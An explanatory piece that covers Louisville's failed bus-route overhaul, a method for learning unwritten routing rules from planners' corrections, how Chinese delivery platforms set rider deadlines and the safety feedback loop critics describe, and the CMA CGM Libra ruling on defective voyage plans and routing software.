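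There were also warnings from other cities. Columbus, Ohio, had started using AlphaRoute's routes in 2022 but went back to its old software during the school year because the district couldn't make changes quickly enough. Cincinnati had to redo its routes and inspect each stop.

The district could have checked much of this itself if it had asked for the right data. AlphaRoute sent it lists of start times and charts of how many buses would be on the road, but not the time each bus would need to complete all its runs. A list of planned finishing times would have shown which routes had no slack. The district also lacked software that could analyse the whole plan quickly.

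There was no fallback either. The district could not reuse the previous year's routes, because it had ended that year with 731 of them and its staff had estimated as early as November 2022 that it would have only about 550 drivers. The district had planned to try new start times at a few schools in August 2022 but decided to change everything at once a year later. That trial would have shown how long loading took while the other schools kept their old routes.

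When the plan failed, the district had to cancel classes for everyone. In April 2024, the school board cut bus services for magnet schools, which offer special programmes to pupils from across the district. Christine Turner, a driver, told WDRB that the following year had been "a dream" by comparison and that the drivers had basically designed their own routes. Since the buses also had fewer pupils to carry, her experience doesn't show whether the new routes or the smaller number of pupils helped more.

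### Learning rules from planners' corrections

The driver the Louisville reporters followed had already changed the order of her stops. The new order seemed to keep children from crossing busy four-lane streets and to give her better places to turn round. If many drivers or planners make the same kind of change, software might be able to learn the rule behind it.

Abdellaoui, Boufous and colleagues (2026) worked with a Canadian forestry company to develop the method in *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling*. The company hauls logs from more than 900 forest sites to 50 mills with about 110 trucks. An exact solver makes a plan, and human planners then spend one to two hours a day changing it to fit rules that the solver's model lacks.

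The method trains models to predict which trips will remain after the planners' changes. A trip here means a particular truck making a particular journey on a particular day. The solver then makes a new plan that minimizes

Σ cᵢxᵢ + λ Σ |xᵢ − pᵢ|,

where cᵢ is the cost of trip i, xᵢ is 1 if the plan includes it and 0 if it doesn't, and pᵢ is the prediction, a number between 0 and 1. The weight λ sets how much the predictions count. The written constraints remain hard, so a prediction can't lead the solver to break them.

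Including a trip adds a penalty of λ(1 − pᵢ), and leaving it out adds λpᵢ. The difference is λ(1 − 2pᵢ). With λ = 200 and a prediction of 0.1, including the trip adds 160 more in penalties than leaving it out, so the solver includes it only if that saves more than 160 elsewhere. A prediction of 0.5 has no effect. The learned rules are therefore soft constraints, though with a large enough λ the solver practically always follows them.

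The researchers used three kinds of model: a linear formula, a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) and a neural network that also uses information about trips that share a start or end point. For each trip, a combined version takes the prediction furthest from 0.5.

The training data came from four years of weekly plans, but the planners' corrections in it were artificial. The company's planners do not always record their changes, and some of those changes are reactions to breakdowns and road closures. The researchers therefore asked the planners for the rules they apply most often, chose five, and had the solver rework each original plan to obey them. They treated the reworked plans, which the planners confirmed were realistic, as the ones the company had carried out.

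The researchers trained the models on 150 weeks and tested them on 20 later weeks. The table shows, in per cent, how much more their plans cost than plans from a solver with the rules written into its model.

| Rule | Linear formula | Decision tree | Neural network | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some trucks may not visit a certain forest site | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| A truck base may not serve certain sites | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
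| Some trucks may not visit two areas on the same day | 3.39 | 4.11 | 3.39 | 1.33 |
| Some mills take no deliveries after a set time | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Only one of two groups of mills gets morning deliveries | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| All five rules | 2.44 | 1.82 | 2.34 | 1.64 |

Every plan in the test followed the rules, but the researchers point out that this is weak evidence of the models' quality, because any model that predicts better than chance would achieve it with a large enough λ. The extra cost is the better measure, and the combined version had the lowest or joint lowest cost in every row. The solver took 17.4 minutes on average with the combined version, compared with 10.2 minutes without any learned rules.

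Abdellaoui and colleagues also give a proof that the combined version can never do worse than the best single model. The proof seems to have a gap. They assume that the solver can follow the best model for every trip, but their method makes it follow the most confident one, which may be wrong.

In tests, the method recovered five known rules from clean data, but this does not show that it can find unknown rules among real corrections, where a correction that follows a rule may look the same as a reaction to a flat tyre. The company is still preparing a trial, so nobody has measured how much of the planners' one to two hours it would save.

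A model trained on real corrections would also learn habits that aren't rules, such as always giving a favourite driver the short trips. If planners had ignored a law that was missing from the solver's model, the trained model would learn to ignore it too. A person should therefore review what the trained model has learned and write the important rules into the solver's model as hard constraints. This is easier with a decision tree, whose questions people can read, than with a neural network.

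The method could not have prevented the problems on Louisville's first day of school, because it needs a history of plans and corrections, and the district had none for its new routes. It also learns which trips to avoid, not how long they take, so it would have left the 30 seconds per stop unchanged. Correcting that figure requires measured times, which a company can average or, like food delivery platforms in China, use to train a model that predicts them. The district's buses already had GPS in December 2022, so the district could probably have checked how long they stood at their stops.

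## Food delivery in China: delivery times set by a trained model

On China's food delivery platforms, a trained model estimates how long each delivery will take, and the estimate becomes the rider's deadline. In Louisville, by contrast, people chose the loading times that made late buses look punctual. The two best-known platforms are Meituan and Ele.me, which is owned by Alibaba and now operates as Taobao Flash Sale. Meituan delivers more than 60 million orders a day with over five million active riders, mostly on electric bikes, according to *Meituan’s Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World’s Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2024).

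Critics suspect a feedback loop. Riders speed, run red lights or ride against traffic to meet their deadlines. Their trips enter the data as evidence that the deadlines were achievable, and the model sets shorter ones. Such a deadline would be a wrong input, because it would make a delivery look feasible when no rider could complete it legally.

### From an order to a deadline

The delivery time estimate covers the period from the customer's order to the handover of the food. Meituan Technology Team's *Deep Learning-Based ETA Estimation in Meituan's Delivery System* describes how the company moved from a simple linear formula to DeepFM. This model combines a neural network with a part that scores pairs of inputs, such as a restaurant and an hour of the day. The inputs describe the customer, the rider, the restaurant, the place and the time. Alibaba Cloud Developer's *How AI Predicts Food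 Delivery Times* describes a deep network at Ele.me that also uses information about riders, and a later step that adjusts the network's output.

Meituan's training penalizes errors unevenly, to favour early arrivals. Usually this means penalizing estimates that are too short more than estimates that are too long. If the penalty per minute is three times as large for estimates that are too short, the best estimate is the time within which three quarters of orders arrive.

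In September 2021, Meituan disclosed that the promised delivery time was the longest of four estimates. According to Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021), one came from the trained model. The other three, which Meituan called protection times, depended on city conditions, how long each step typically takes, and distance.

A second system assigns the orders. Every 30 seconds, it collects the new orders in a city and plans a route for each rider who might take them. It scores each pairing of rider and order, for example by how late the food would be and how much further the rider would travel, and picks a good overall assignment in less than ten seconds. The route planner's two main constraints are that the rider must pick up each order before delivering it and can't carry more than a set load. Neither constraint concerns traffic law, and lateness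 worsens a route's score but doesn't rule the route out.

In the software, the deadline is a soft constraint, but riders had to treat it almost as a hard one. In September 2020, the Chinese magazine *Renwu* published a six-month investigation, available in English as Chuang's *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System* (2020). It reported that gig riders lost half their fee if they were a minute late. Full-time riders belonged to local stations, where the whole staff's pay could fall if too many orders were late.

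### How a deadline could keep shrinking

Law-breaking creates a feedback loop only if riders respond to shorter deadlines by going faster still. If a trip takes 30 minutes legally and half the riders always save five minutes by riding against the traffic, a model that predicts the average will lower its estimate to 27.5 minutes. That is already too short for anyone who obeys the law, but the estimate will stay there unless riders speed up in response.

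Now suppose that a share p of riders break whatever rules they must to arrive m minutes before the deadline, because lateness is expensive. The others obey the law and take T minutes. If each new deadline is the average of the previous trips, then

Lₙ₊₁ = p(Lₙ − m) + (1 − p)T,

where Lₙ is the deadline in round n. It settles at T − pm/(1 − p). The table uses a legal time of 30 minutes and a margin of two minutes, and compares the average with the three-quarters rule described above.

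| How the deadline is set | Riders who break rules | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of past trips | 50% | 29 | 28.5 | 28.3 | 28 |
| Average of past trips | 80% | 28.4 | 27.1 | 26.1 | 22, if riders can go that fast |
| Time that covers three quarters of trips | 50% | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Time that covers three quarters of trips | 80% | 28 | 26 | 24 | As fast as riders can go |

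The three-quarters rule protects riders completely as long as most of the slow, legal trips remain in the data. Once more than three quarters of riders break the rules, it does worse than the average, because the slow trips no longer affect the deadline. Real trips vary far more than these example trips, so the change would be less abrupt. Meituan's protection times could also stop the deadline from falling, unless the company calculates them from the same trips. The time that each step "typically takes" could easily reflect trips on which riders ran red lights.

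### What is documented and what is not

A former Meituan station manager told *Renwu* that the maximum time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. The industry's average delivery time fell by ten minutes between 2016 and 2019.

Riders also admitted that they broke the law to keep up. One in Shanghai rode against the traffic on almost every order and thought it saved him five minutes each time. Another estimated that he could deliver only half as many orders if he obeyed every rule. The app also sent some riders the wrong way. A rider in Guizhou gave *Renwu* a screenshot in which Meituan's navigation directed him against the traffic for nearly two kilometres. A blogger who worked as a rider for a few days found that the app used walking directions, which ignore the direction of traffic, and based its time estimate on them. The lack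 of a rule about traffic direction would make deadlines too short even if no model had ever learned from a violation.

The clearest evidence that violations entered the training data came from Shanghai's market regulator (上海市市场监督管理局). In a 2025 reply to a city legislator, *对市十六届人大三次会议第0115号代表建议的答复*, it addressed the public's concern that traffic violations kept shortening the estimated times. It said that platforms had removed orders with violations, and orders with implausibly short times, from their samples, which means the samples had included such orders. The reply gives no figures for how many there were or how much the estimates changed.

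Nobody has shown how much of the shortening came from the loop. The station manager received three notices from Meituan to speed up, and the limits fell in large yearly steps. That looks more like decisions by Meituan's managers than a gradual fall in the model's estimates, although the managers may have relied on data from the same trips.

Liang and colleagues, most of whom work for Meituan, report that the assignment system has cut the average delivery time by 20.96 per cent and the distance per order by 23.77 per cent since 2019. Shorter distances can't explain the whole time saving, because they don't speed up cooking or waiting for lifts. The rest could come from less waiting, better timing or faster riding, and the paper does not separate their effects.

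The assignment system does learn from riders' behaviour in another way. For each possible route r, a program calculates a penalty g(r) from the distance, the time, the route's complexity and the rider's preferences. It turns these penalties into probabilities with the formula that the route-building network POMO applies to ports, using −g(r) as the score, so a route with a lower penalty is more probable. Training adjusts the weights in g to make the routes that riders took as probable as possible. A route here specifies the order of stops but not the streets, so the model does not directly learn to ride against the traffic. But if riders often serve two customers on opposite sides of a main road by crossing illegally, it can learn to favour routes that visit those customers one after the other.

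*MRGRP* (2025) describes a newer route predictor that Meituan trained on 10 million real routes. The predictor cut the average error in predicted arrival times by 13 to 16 per cent. That error is measured against what riders did, so a model can be very accurate and still predict times that depend on riders breaking the law.

### Accidents and offences

*Renwu* reported, citing Shanghai traffic police, that a delivery rider was killed or injured in the city about every two days in the first half of 2017. Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) reports 117 accidents in Shanghai in 2017, with nine people killed and 134 injured, but that count includes parcel couriers. HKU's *Food Delivery Platform* reports 325 accidents involving food delivery riders, and five deaths, in the first half of 2019.

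Accidents therefore seem to have become more than five times as frequent, while deaths stayed at about the same rate. Part of the increase may come from counting minor accidents that the earlier figure left out. The numbers of riders and orders also grew, and none of these figures is adjusted for that growth.

Police in Chengdu reported nearly 10,000 violations by delivery riders in 2018, along with 196 accidents and 155 casualties. Police in Guangzhou reported 2,000 violations in September 2018, half by Meituan riders. These numbers depend on how many officers were watching, and Meituan's share means little unless we know what share of the city's riders worked for Meituan.

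Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who has interviewed nearly a hundred riders, told *Renwu* that shrinking delivery times were the most important cause of the accidents. Her interviews support the view that riders feel this pressure, but they can't separate its effect from that of other causes, such as fatigue. Beijing riders worked an average of 11.4 hours a day and 28.7 days a month, according to a 2018 survey cited in Pekingnology's *Connecting some of the dots before Meituan sheds $60 bln in valuation*.

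Peer-reviewed research does not settle the question either. *Reducing traffic violations in the online food delivery industry*, a case study of Xi'an, lists limited delivery time as one source of pressure, along with the number of orders, the wish to earn more and competition between riders. A 2021 study of riders in China by Wang and others, summarized in *Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China*, found that riders who knew the traffic rules better had a lower risk of accidents. That suggests training could help, but a rider who knows a rule can still break it to be on time.

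*Work-related musculoskeletal disorders among gig-based food delivery workers* pools studies from several countries and puts the prevalence of road accidents among delivery workers at 25 per cent. Over 95 per cent of the variation between the studies reflects real differences rather than chance, so the average can't be applied to Chinese riders.

### From "strictest algorithm" to a points system

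The platforms responded within days of the *Renwu* report. Ele.me let customers offer riders another five or ten minutes, which critics saw as passing responsibility to customers. According to Sixth Tone, it also promised not to punish riders with good records for late deliveries, and Meituan promised an eight-minute buffer. Riders pointed out that the unrealistic directions remained.

In July 2021, seven national bodies, led by the State Administration for Market Regulation, issued guidance on riders' rights. Under the guidance, platforms may not assess riders by the "strictest algorithm". They should set standards for punctuality and the number of orders by *suanfa quzhong*, roughly "taking the middle", and relax delivery times. After a rider has made deliveries continuously for four hours, the system should send them no new orders for 20 minutes.

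The guidance gives no formula for the middle. If the middle is the median, the time within which half of trips finish, the guidance protects riders only while fewer than half of them break the rules. In the example above, where 80 per cent break them, the median would fall by two minutes each round, as the time set by the three-quarters rule does.

According to 赵 (2026), in *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商*, Meituan began replacing fines for full-time riders with a star rating in 2022. In December 2024, it started testing a points system, modelled on driving licences, for gig riders in Quanzhou. Late riders lose points instead of money, and those who lose too many have to take training or stop accepting orders for a time. Taobao Flash Sale also moved to a score that rises with good service and falls with lateness. On 26 November 2026, China's national trade union federation announced agreements with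 18 transport and delivery platforms covering more than 25 million workers. Under these agreements, Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale have ended deductions for late deliveries.

Regulators also addressed delivery deadlines. In December 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation published a recommended national standard for food delivery, which the big platforms said they would follow voluntarily (Cheng, *New rules for food delivery sector*, 2025). Platforms in Shanghai now allow riders at least 30 minutes for short trips, according to another reply from the city's regulator (上海市市场监督管理局, *对市十六届人大四次会议第1220号代表建议的答复*, 2026). National guidelines published in April 2026 require platforms to consult unions and workers' representatives when they change delivery-time rules (Xinhua, *From algorithms to social protection*, 2026).

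In August 2026, Meituan, Taobao Flash Sale and JD agreed with regulators on new rules for Beijing, listed in 央视新闻's *外卖平台“破卷向善” 三大平台将在京率先落地“红灯停表* (2026). The platforms will assume an average speed of at most 15 kilometres an hour when they calculate delivery times for electric bikes. They will add back the time riders spend at red lights, allow more time in bad weather, and stop lowering riders' scores when a restaurant is slow.

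### Measured effects

The red-light measure started in Suzhou in July 2026. City police share the timing of their traffic lights, the app matches it with the rider's position and direction, and the platform extends the deadline by the length of the wait. According to the Xinhua news agency's report *从“红灯停表”看算法向善* (2026), Meituan extended the deadlines for 4.24 million deliveries in Beijing between 13 August and 5 November, by an average of 45 seconds each.

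That is about 50,000 orders a day, and 45 seconds is 2.5 per cent of a 30-minute delivery. One rider told Xinhua that the delivery countdown still doesn't pause at some red lights. Other riders don't use the function because it works only with the platform's own navigation. Taobao Flash Sale argues for a minimum time for every order and allowances for stairs and lifts as well as red lights.

Ending fines for late deliveries seems to have harmed customers little. 中国宁波网's *算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (2026), a news report from Ningbo, says that late deliveries rose by about 0.8 per cent in some pilot cities while complaints fell by 12 per cent. It does not name the source of these figures or make clear whether the rise in late deliveries is in per cent or percentage points. One rider said that he no longer panics at a red light. Another, who is usually on time, said that the change affected him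 little and that five to ten more minutes would help.

Neither report gives accident figures. Because districts get the new function at different times, police could run a good test by comparing accidents and red-light violations per order in districts that have it and similar districts still waiting for it. They would also have to check whether riders use the extra time to take more orders.

### The time a legal trip needs

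A Beijing regulator, Wang Bo, said that platforms treat their core algorithms as trade secrets and that the law doesn't settle whether a delivery should take 25, 30 or 40 minutes. His remarks appear in 央视新闻's *从比速度转向比质量 外卖平台如何破解“内卷式”竞争* (2026). Traffic law does, however, imply a minimum time for each trip, and a checker could calculate it without knowing how the platform's model works. For a single order, the time is

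T = max(a, f) + r + w + h,

where a is when the rider can legally reach the restaurant and f is when the food is ready, both counted from the customer's order. The ride to the customer takes r at a legal speed on a legal route, w is the waiting time at red lights, and h is the time from the kerb to the customer's door.

*Potential-Based Greedy Matching for Dynamic Delivery Pooling* (2025) describes public Meituan data in which restaurants needed an estimated 12 minutes to prepare an order, and riders took an average of 10.1 minutes to pick one up after accepting it. For example, an order might be ready after 12 minutes, with the rider already there. Riding three kilometres at 15 kilometres an hour would then take another 12 minutes. Three minutes at red lights and five to reach the door would bring the total to 32 minutes.

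This fits the 38-minute limit of 2018, but not the 30-minute limit that *Renwu* reported for one rider in Chongqing. If the rider waits 15 minutes for a lift, as some riders described, the delivery takes 42 minutes or more and exceeds both limits. Shanghai's 30-minute minimum would be enough for trips of up to 2.6 kilometres without such a wait.

Chinese traffic law limits electric bikes in cycle lanes to 15 kilometres an hour, so a rider who never exceeds the limit will average less than that, even without red lights.

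The checker also has to cover all the orders a rider is carrying, up to five at lunchtime. If the rider in the example first makes another delivery, with a four-minute detour and five minutes at the door, the food arrives after 41 minutes. The promised time may have been realistic for that order alone. The checker can use the same single pass as for the van with four customers, with legal riding times as the input. If an order fails the check, the platform can give it to another rider or tell the customer to expect it later.

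### Learning legal times from illegal trips

These times are hard to fill in when much of the data comes from riders who broke the rules. Removing trips with violations, as the Shanghai platforms did, helps less than one might expect.

Suppose a trip takes 26 minutes when the lights are green and 34 when they are red, and each happens half the time. The average legal time is 30 minutes. When the lights are red, half the riders run them and finish in 28 minutes, so the average recorded time is 28.5 minutes. Removing the trips with violations raises it only to 28.7, because those trips all happened when the lights were red, which leaves two thirds of the remaining trips with green lights.

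The platform can correct this by giving more weight to the legal trips made under the same conditions. If a share q of riders broke the rules in those conditions, each legal trip counts 1/(1 − q) times. Here q is 1/2, so each legal trip with red lights counts twice, and the average returns to 30 minutes.

This method works only if the platform can detect the violations. Police records cover only the riders who were caught. GPS data can reveal wrong-way riding and speeding, but detecting red-light running also requires signal data, which Suzhou and Beijing have begun to share. The method also fails at a junction where every rider takes the same illegal shortcut, because there are no legal trips to count.

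It is therefore safer to calculate riding time from a map with one-way streets, speed limits and signal timings than from averages of past rides, which can include riders who broke traffic rules. From 2022, Meituan added time for red lights based on how long riders had stopped at each junction. If the average included riders who didn't stop, the allowance was too short. Live signal data avoids that error.

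The time riders spend waiting for food and lifts has to be measured, and riders can also distort these measurements. *Renwu* found that some riders marked orders as delivered while still waiting for the lift, so the recorded trip ended too early. A platform could check its estimates by paying a sample of riders by the hour to make ordinary deliveries without a deadline, then comparing their times with the model's predictions for the same trips.

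## The grounding of the CMA CGM Libra: when a defective voyage plan makes the ship unseaworthy

A ship on an international voyage needs a plan for the whole passage before it leaves port. If the plan is defective and the ship runs aground because of it, the owner may have to bear costs that the cargo owners would otherwise share. The UK Supreme Court settled this in 2021, in a case about the CMA CGM Libra, a container ship that struck a shoal off the Chinese port of Xiamen. The ship's officers had made the plan on a paper chart, but the court's reasoning probably also applies to routes that software proposes.

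### How the ship left the channel

Most of the facts come from the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Alize 1954 and another v Allianz Elementar Versicherungs AG and others* (2021). The Libra sailed for Hong Kong just after midnight on 18 May 2011. It carried 5,983 containers, according to *The CMA CGM Libra* (2020), an account by the owners' law firm, Reed Smith. The way out to sea was the fairway, a dredged channel between buoys.

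The UK Hydrographic Office, which published the crew's chart, also issues notices about dangers that the printed charts don't show. One notice on board gave the least depth in the fairway as 14 metres, which was enough for the Libra at any tide. It also contained a warning that many depths in the port and its approaches were less than the chart showed. The trial judge, Nigel Teare, found that a careful officer would have concluded that the ship was safe inside the fairway but not outside it. The second officer and the master prepared the plan but did not copy the warning into it or onto the chart.

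The planned route stayed in the fairway, but on the way out the master decided to leave it and pass to the west of a buoy that marked a shoal in the middle of the channel. He did so because, according to Nautilus Federation's *Nautilus questions unseaworthy ruling*, the port's traffic service had warned him of shallow water on the east side when the ship came in. The ship then ran onto a shoal that the chart did not show. The charted depths there were over 30 metres, according to Russell and Coldrick's *Unseaworthiness and Passage Planning*. Second World War mines had affected the quality of the survey in that area, as the UK P&I Club's *How Important Is Passage Planning?* explains.

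Teare found the master's decision negligent. He also found that the master would most probably have stayed in the fairway if the chart had carried the warning, so the defective plan was a cause of the grounding as well.

### What an automatic check would have found

Electronic chart systems can check a route automatically by comparing it with the charted depths. The Libra's planned route was feasible and would rightly have passed such a check, because the fairway was deep enough, but the plan lacked a warning about the water on either side.

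The route that the master actually took might have passed too. The ship's draft must have been less than 14 metres, since that depth was enough for it, so a charted depth of 30 metres would have left more than 16 metres to spare. No normal safety margin would have caught an error that large. The chart did show one depth of 1.2 metres that may have been part of the shoal, so a check that required the route to stay well away from every shallow spot might have raised an alarm. Otherwise, a check would have flagged the route only if someone had marked the waters outside the fairway as an area to avoid.

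Whether the check warned the master or reassured him would also have depended on the chart it used. Clyde & Co's *"CMA CGM LIBRA" General Average defence*, by the cargo owners' law firm, describes the ship as having an electronic chart system but no official electronic charts. According to Reed Smith's *London Maritime Arbitrators Association Law Review* (2020), the official electronic chart showed the shoal, but the paper chart and the updates for the ship's own electronic system did not. The trial judge did not consider this difference between the charts a cause of the grounding.

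### Sharing the cost of a rescue

General average is an old principle of maritime law under which everyone with property at risk on a voyage shares the cost of saving it. If a ship worth $30 million runs aground with cargo worth $70 million, and tugs pull it free for $1 million, the shipowner pays $300,000 and the cargo owners pay $700,000, divided among them by the value of their goods.

Salvage of the Libra cost about US$9.5 million, and the claim in general average came to about US$13 million. About 8 per cent of the cargo owners refused to pay their share, and the shipowners sued them for roughly US$800,000.

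A shipowner can't recover these contributions if its own breach of the contract of carriage caused the loss. The cargo owners argued that the Libra's owners had broken the contract by letting the ship sail with a defective plan.

### Care before departure, protection at sea

The contracts incorporated the Hague Rules, a 1924 international convention that more than 95 states have ratified in its original or an amended form. Before the Rules, English law treated the promise of a seaworthy ship as absolute, so carriers were liable even if they had taken every care. During the nineteenth century, shipping lines used their bargaining power to add more and more exceptions to their contracts, and cargo owners demanded a fairer balance.

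Under the Rules, the carrier must exercise due diligence, in effect reasonable care, to make the ship seaworthy, including properly crewed, equipped and supplied, before and at the beginning of the voyage. In return, the carrier is not liable for errors the master or crew make in navigating or managing the ship. If unseaworthiness causes a loss, the carrier must prove that it exercised due diligence.

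The usual test of seaworthiness, from a textbook of 1900, is whether a prudent owner who knew of the defect would have corrected it before sending the ship to sea. Teare thought it "inconceivable" that a prudent owner would have let the Libra leave with the plan it had.

He relied partly on guidelines that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted in 1999. They divide voyage planning into four stages. The table shows how the Supreme Court's reasoning applies to a careless mistake at each stage.

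| Stage | What the crew does | Does the exception for navigational errors protect the owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisal | Collects up-to-date charts, notices and warnings, and identifies dangerous areas | No, if the mistake makes the ship unseaworthy |
| Planning | Marks the route from berth to berth and all areas of danger, and the master approves it | No, if the mistake makes the ship unseaworthy |
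| Execution | Follows the plan or decides to depart from it | Normally yes |
| Monitoring | Compares the ship's progress with the plan and records any changes | Normally yes |

The exception doesn't protect the owner from the consequences of a mistake at sea caused by poor systems or carelessness in choosing the crew.

The master also has a legal duty to plan the voyage before departure, leave enough room to pass safely and anticipate all known hazards. The Centre for Maritime Law's *Unity Ship Group SA v Euroins Insurance JSC (The Happy Aras)* (2026) cites the SOLAS convention on safety at sea as the source of this duty.

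### Why the owners lost

The owners argued that seaworthiness is a quality of the ship and its equipment, while navigation is what the crew does with them. They said a voyage plan is a set of navigational decisions, so a mistake in the plan fell under the exception even if the crew made it before departure.

The Supreme Court accepted that planning is part of navigation and that leaving out the warning was the kind of error the exception covers. But an owner can't rely on the exception when a careless failure to make the ship seaworthy caused the loss. The court followed a 1959 case in which crew members used an acetylene torch to thaw frozen pipes in port and started a fire that destroyed the ship. The carrier was liable because the ship became unseaworthy before it sailed. If the same thing had happened at sea, the exceptions would probably have protected the carrier. Liability therefore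 depends on when the ship became unseaworthy, even if the mistake was navigational.

The court also held that a ship can be unseaworthy because of something other than an attribute of the ship itself. In one earlier case, a ship was unseaworthy because it had called at Mombasa, where there was plague, so the port of Marseille would fumigate it on arrival and ruin its cargo of lemons. Courts had also found ships unseaworthy because of inadequate charts or piping plans. The Libra's owners accepted that an out-of-date chart could make a ship unseaworthy. The court saw no meaningful difference between such a chart and one without a necessary warning, since either can mislead the officer using it.

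The owners also argued that they had exercised due diligence because they had hired competent officers, supplied the chart and the notice, and had a proper system for planning voyages. They said they could not be expected to second-guess a master's navigational decisions whenever a ship left port. Teare had found the master competent, and the cargo owners' expert did not criticize the company's safety management system or its audits.

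This was not enough, because the owner is responsible for the work of making the ship seaworthy as well as for choosing the people who do it. In the leading case, from 1961, a fitter from a reputable repair firm did not properly tighten the nuts on a ship's inspection covers after a survey. The fault was not visible. The covers came loose in rough weather, and seawater damaged the cargo. The carrier was liable for the fitter's carelessness, although he worked for an independent firm. The Libra's owners were in a weaker position, since the careless planners were their own officers.

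This duty has limits. A carrier is not liable for a hidden fault that a shipbuilder left in the ship before the carrier took it over, or for undeclared dangerous goods that a customer packed into a container. But it may be liable if a careful inspection after it took control of the ship or cargo would have revealed the problem.

The court recognized that its ruling might lead to more claims against shipowners, but it expected many of them to fail because bad navigation during the voyage, rather than a defective plan, often causes a grounding. The Libra was different because the missing warning strongly influenced the master's decision, and careful navigation would not have revealed the shoal in time.

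### The Happy Aras: a poor plan that was not to blame

The Admiralty Court's January 2026 judgment in *Unity Ship Group S.A. v Euroins Insurance JSC* showed how much depends on what caused the grounding. The Happy Aras, a small bulk carrier, ran aground in southern Turkey in March 2023 while carrying soya beans from Ukraine. The second officer had prepared the voyage plan on a standard form, without a learned planner. Experts for both sides criticized the plan, for example because it had no waypoints for the Bosphorus and the Dardanelles. But they agreed that the ship would not have run aground if the crew had followed it.

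The cargo owners' insurer argued that, after the Libra ruling, it no longer had to prove that a defect in the plan had caused the grounding. The court disagreed, and also held that the plan alone did not make the ship unseaworthy. Dow and Cooper (2026), in *Shipping*, a law firm's review, conclude that not every defect in a plan makes a ship unseaworthy. They add that cargo owners now routinely search voyage plans for defects after an accident but often overlook that they must also prove that the defect caused the accident.

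The shipowner lost the case anyway because the master was incompetent and it could not prove that it had taken due care in appointing him. He had turned early to save a few minutes, stopped recording the ship's position, sent the lookout below to make tea and then missed the next turn at about 20:35. The ship continued at about nine knots for 23 minutes, covering roughly three and a half nautical miles, until it hit land.

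Two automatic checks could have alerted the crew. The radar can sound an alarm when the ship strays too far from its planned track or gets too close to land, but the master had apparently not set the limits. The bridge also had a watch alarm, which the officer on duty had to answer every 3 to 12 minutes. It appears to have been working, so it should have gone off at least once after the missed turn. One expert suggested that the master may have been so used to the alarm that he answered it without thinking.

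Neither check would have prevented the grounding of the Libra. Its master was awake and had left the planned track on purpose, so he would have learned nothing new from an off-track alarm. Such alarms also can't detect a mistake in the plan, because they use the plan as the reference.

### Routes proposed by software

Neither court considered voyage-optimization software, so how these rules apply to it is a matter of inference.

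Suppose the software lists a ship's draft as 11 metres when the ship is loaded to 13 metres, and proposes a route over a shoal 12 metres deep. The master approves the route without checking the draft, and the ship runs aground. A prudent owner who knew of the error would have corrected it before departure, so the ship was probably unseaworthy. The owner could not escape liability by showing that it had bought good software and trained the master to use it.

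It would probably not help the owner if the supplier sold the software as advice the master was free to reject. Accepting the route is part of preparing the ship for the voyage, and the owner is responsible if the master does it carelessly. The owner's position would be better if the master had checked the data with reasonable care and still could not have found the error.

Software could also repeat the Libra's defect even if the route it proposes is safe. If it returns only a list of waypoints, the officers still have to mark the dangers on either side. These marks matter most where a shortcut looks safe on the chart, because a master may be tempted to take it.

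But a plan the ship cannot carry out does not always make it unseaworthy. In a 1982 case, a ship had loaded too much cargo to pass through the Panama Canal, and the court held that it was seaworthy because the mistake caused only delay and expense. Software that ignored a port's draft limit might therefore produce a plan the ship could not carry out, but the ship would still be seaworthy if it could wait safely outside the port.

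A defect that the crew can easily correct before it becomes dangerous may not count either. The Supreme Court gave the example of an open porthole that the crew can reach and close during the voyage. An owner might argue that the officers would have noticed a bad section of the route long before they reached it. That would be difficult to argue for a shoal just outside the harbour, and it would not be easy for a distant one, because the IMO guidelines call for a plan of the whole voyage before departure.

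#### A change during the voyage

Suppose next that the original plan was sound, but on the fifth day the software proposes a detour around a storm. The master accepts it without looking at the chart, and the ship hits a reef. This is normally a navigational error during the voyage, so the exception should protect the owner.

The answer could change if the cause of the mistake was already on board at departure. If the software's charts were out of date when the ship left port, the cargo owners could argue that the ship was unseaworthy from the start, even though the defect took five days to cause damage. They could argue the same if the draft figure was already wrong or someone had switched off a depth check before departure. Investigators would therefore need a record of the software's settings and data at departure, as well as the route it proposed later.

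#### An omission by an outside supplier

If an owner pays an outside firm to prepare routes and one of the firm's employees leaves out a warning for a particular voyage, the closest comparison is the fitter who failed to tighten the nuts. The firm is doing part of the work of making the ship ready, so the owner would probably be liable for its carelessness, even if the owner had chosen a firm with an excellent reputation. Whether the owner could then recover the money from the firm is a separate question.

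A hidden programming error is harder to classify. If the developer made it years before the owner bought the software, it resembles the shipbuilder's hidden fault, for which the carrier is not liable unless a careful inspection would have revealed it. But many suppliers update their software regularly, and an error in an update that arrives while the owner is operating the ship looks more like the repairer's mistake. A court's choice between these comparisons could depend on whether the supplier had sold a finished product or was providing a continuing service.

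The standard of care can also rise. The Supreme Court noted that what makes a ship seaworthy depends on the knowledge and practice of the time. If most well-run ships check their routes automatically, a prudent owner may have to do so too. An owner who lets the crew switch off such a check could then find it hard to prove due diligence.

### The IMO's code for autonomous ships

In May 2026, the IMO adopted a voluntary code for cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions and invited governments to apply it from 1 July 2026. The text is in the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would enter into force in January 2032, according to the Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). Having more automation does not by itself bring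 a ship under the code, so it probably doesn't cover a conventional ship whose officers only consult routing software.

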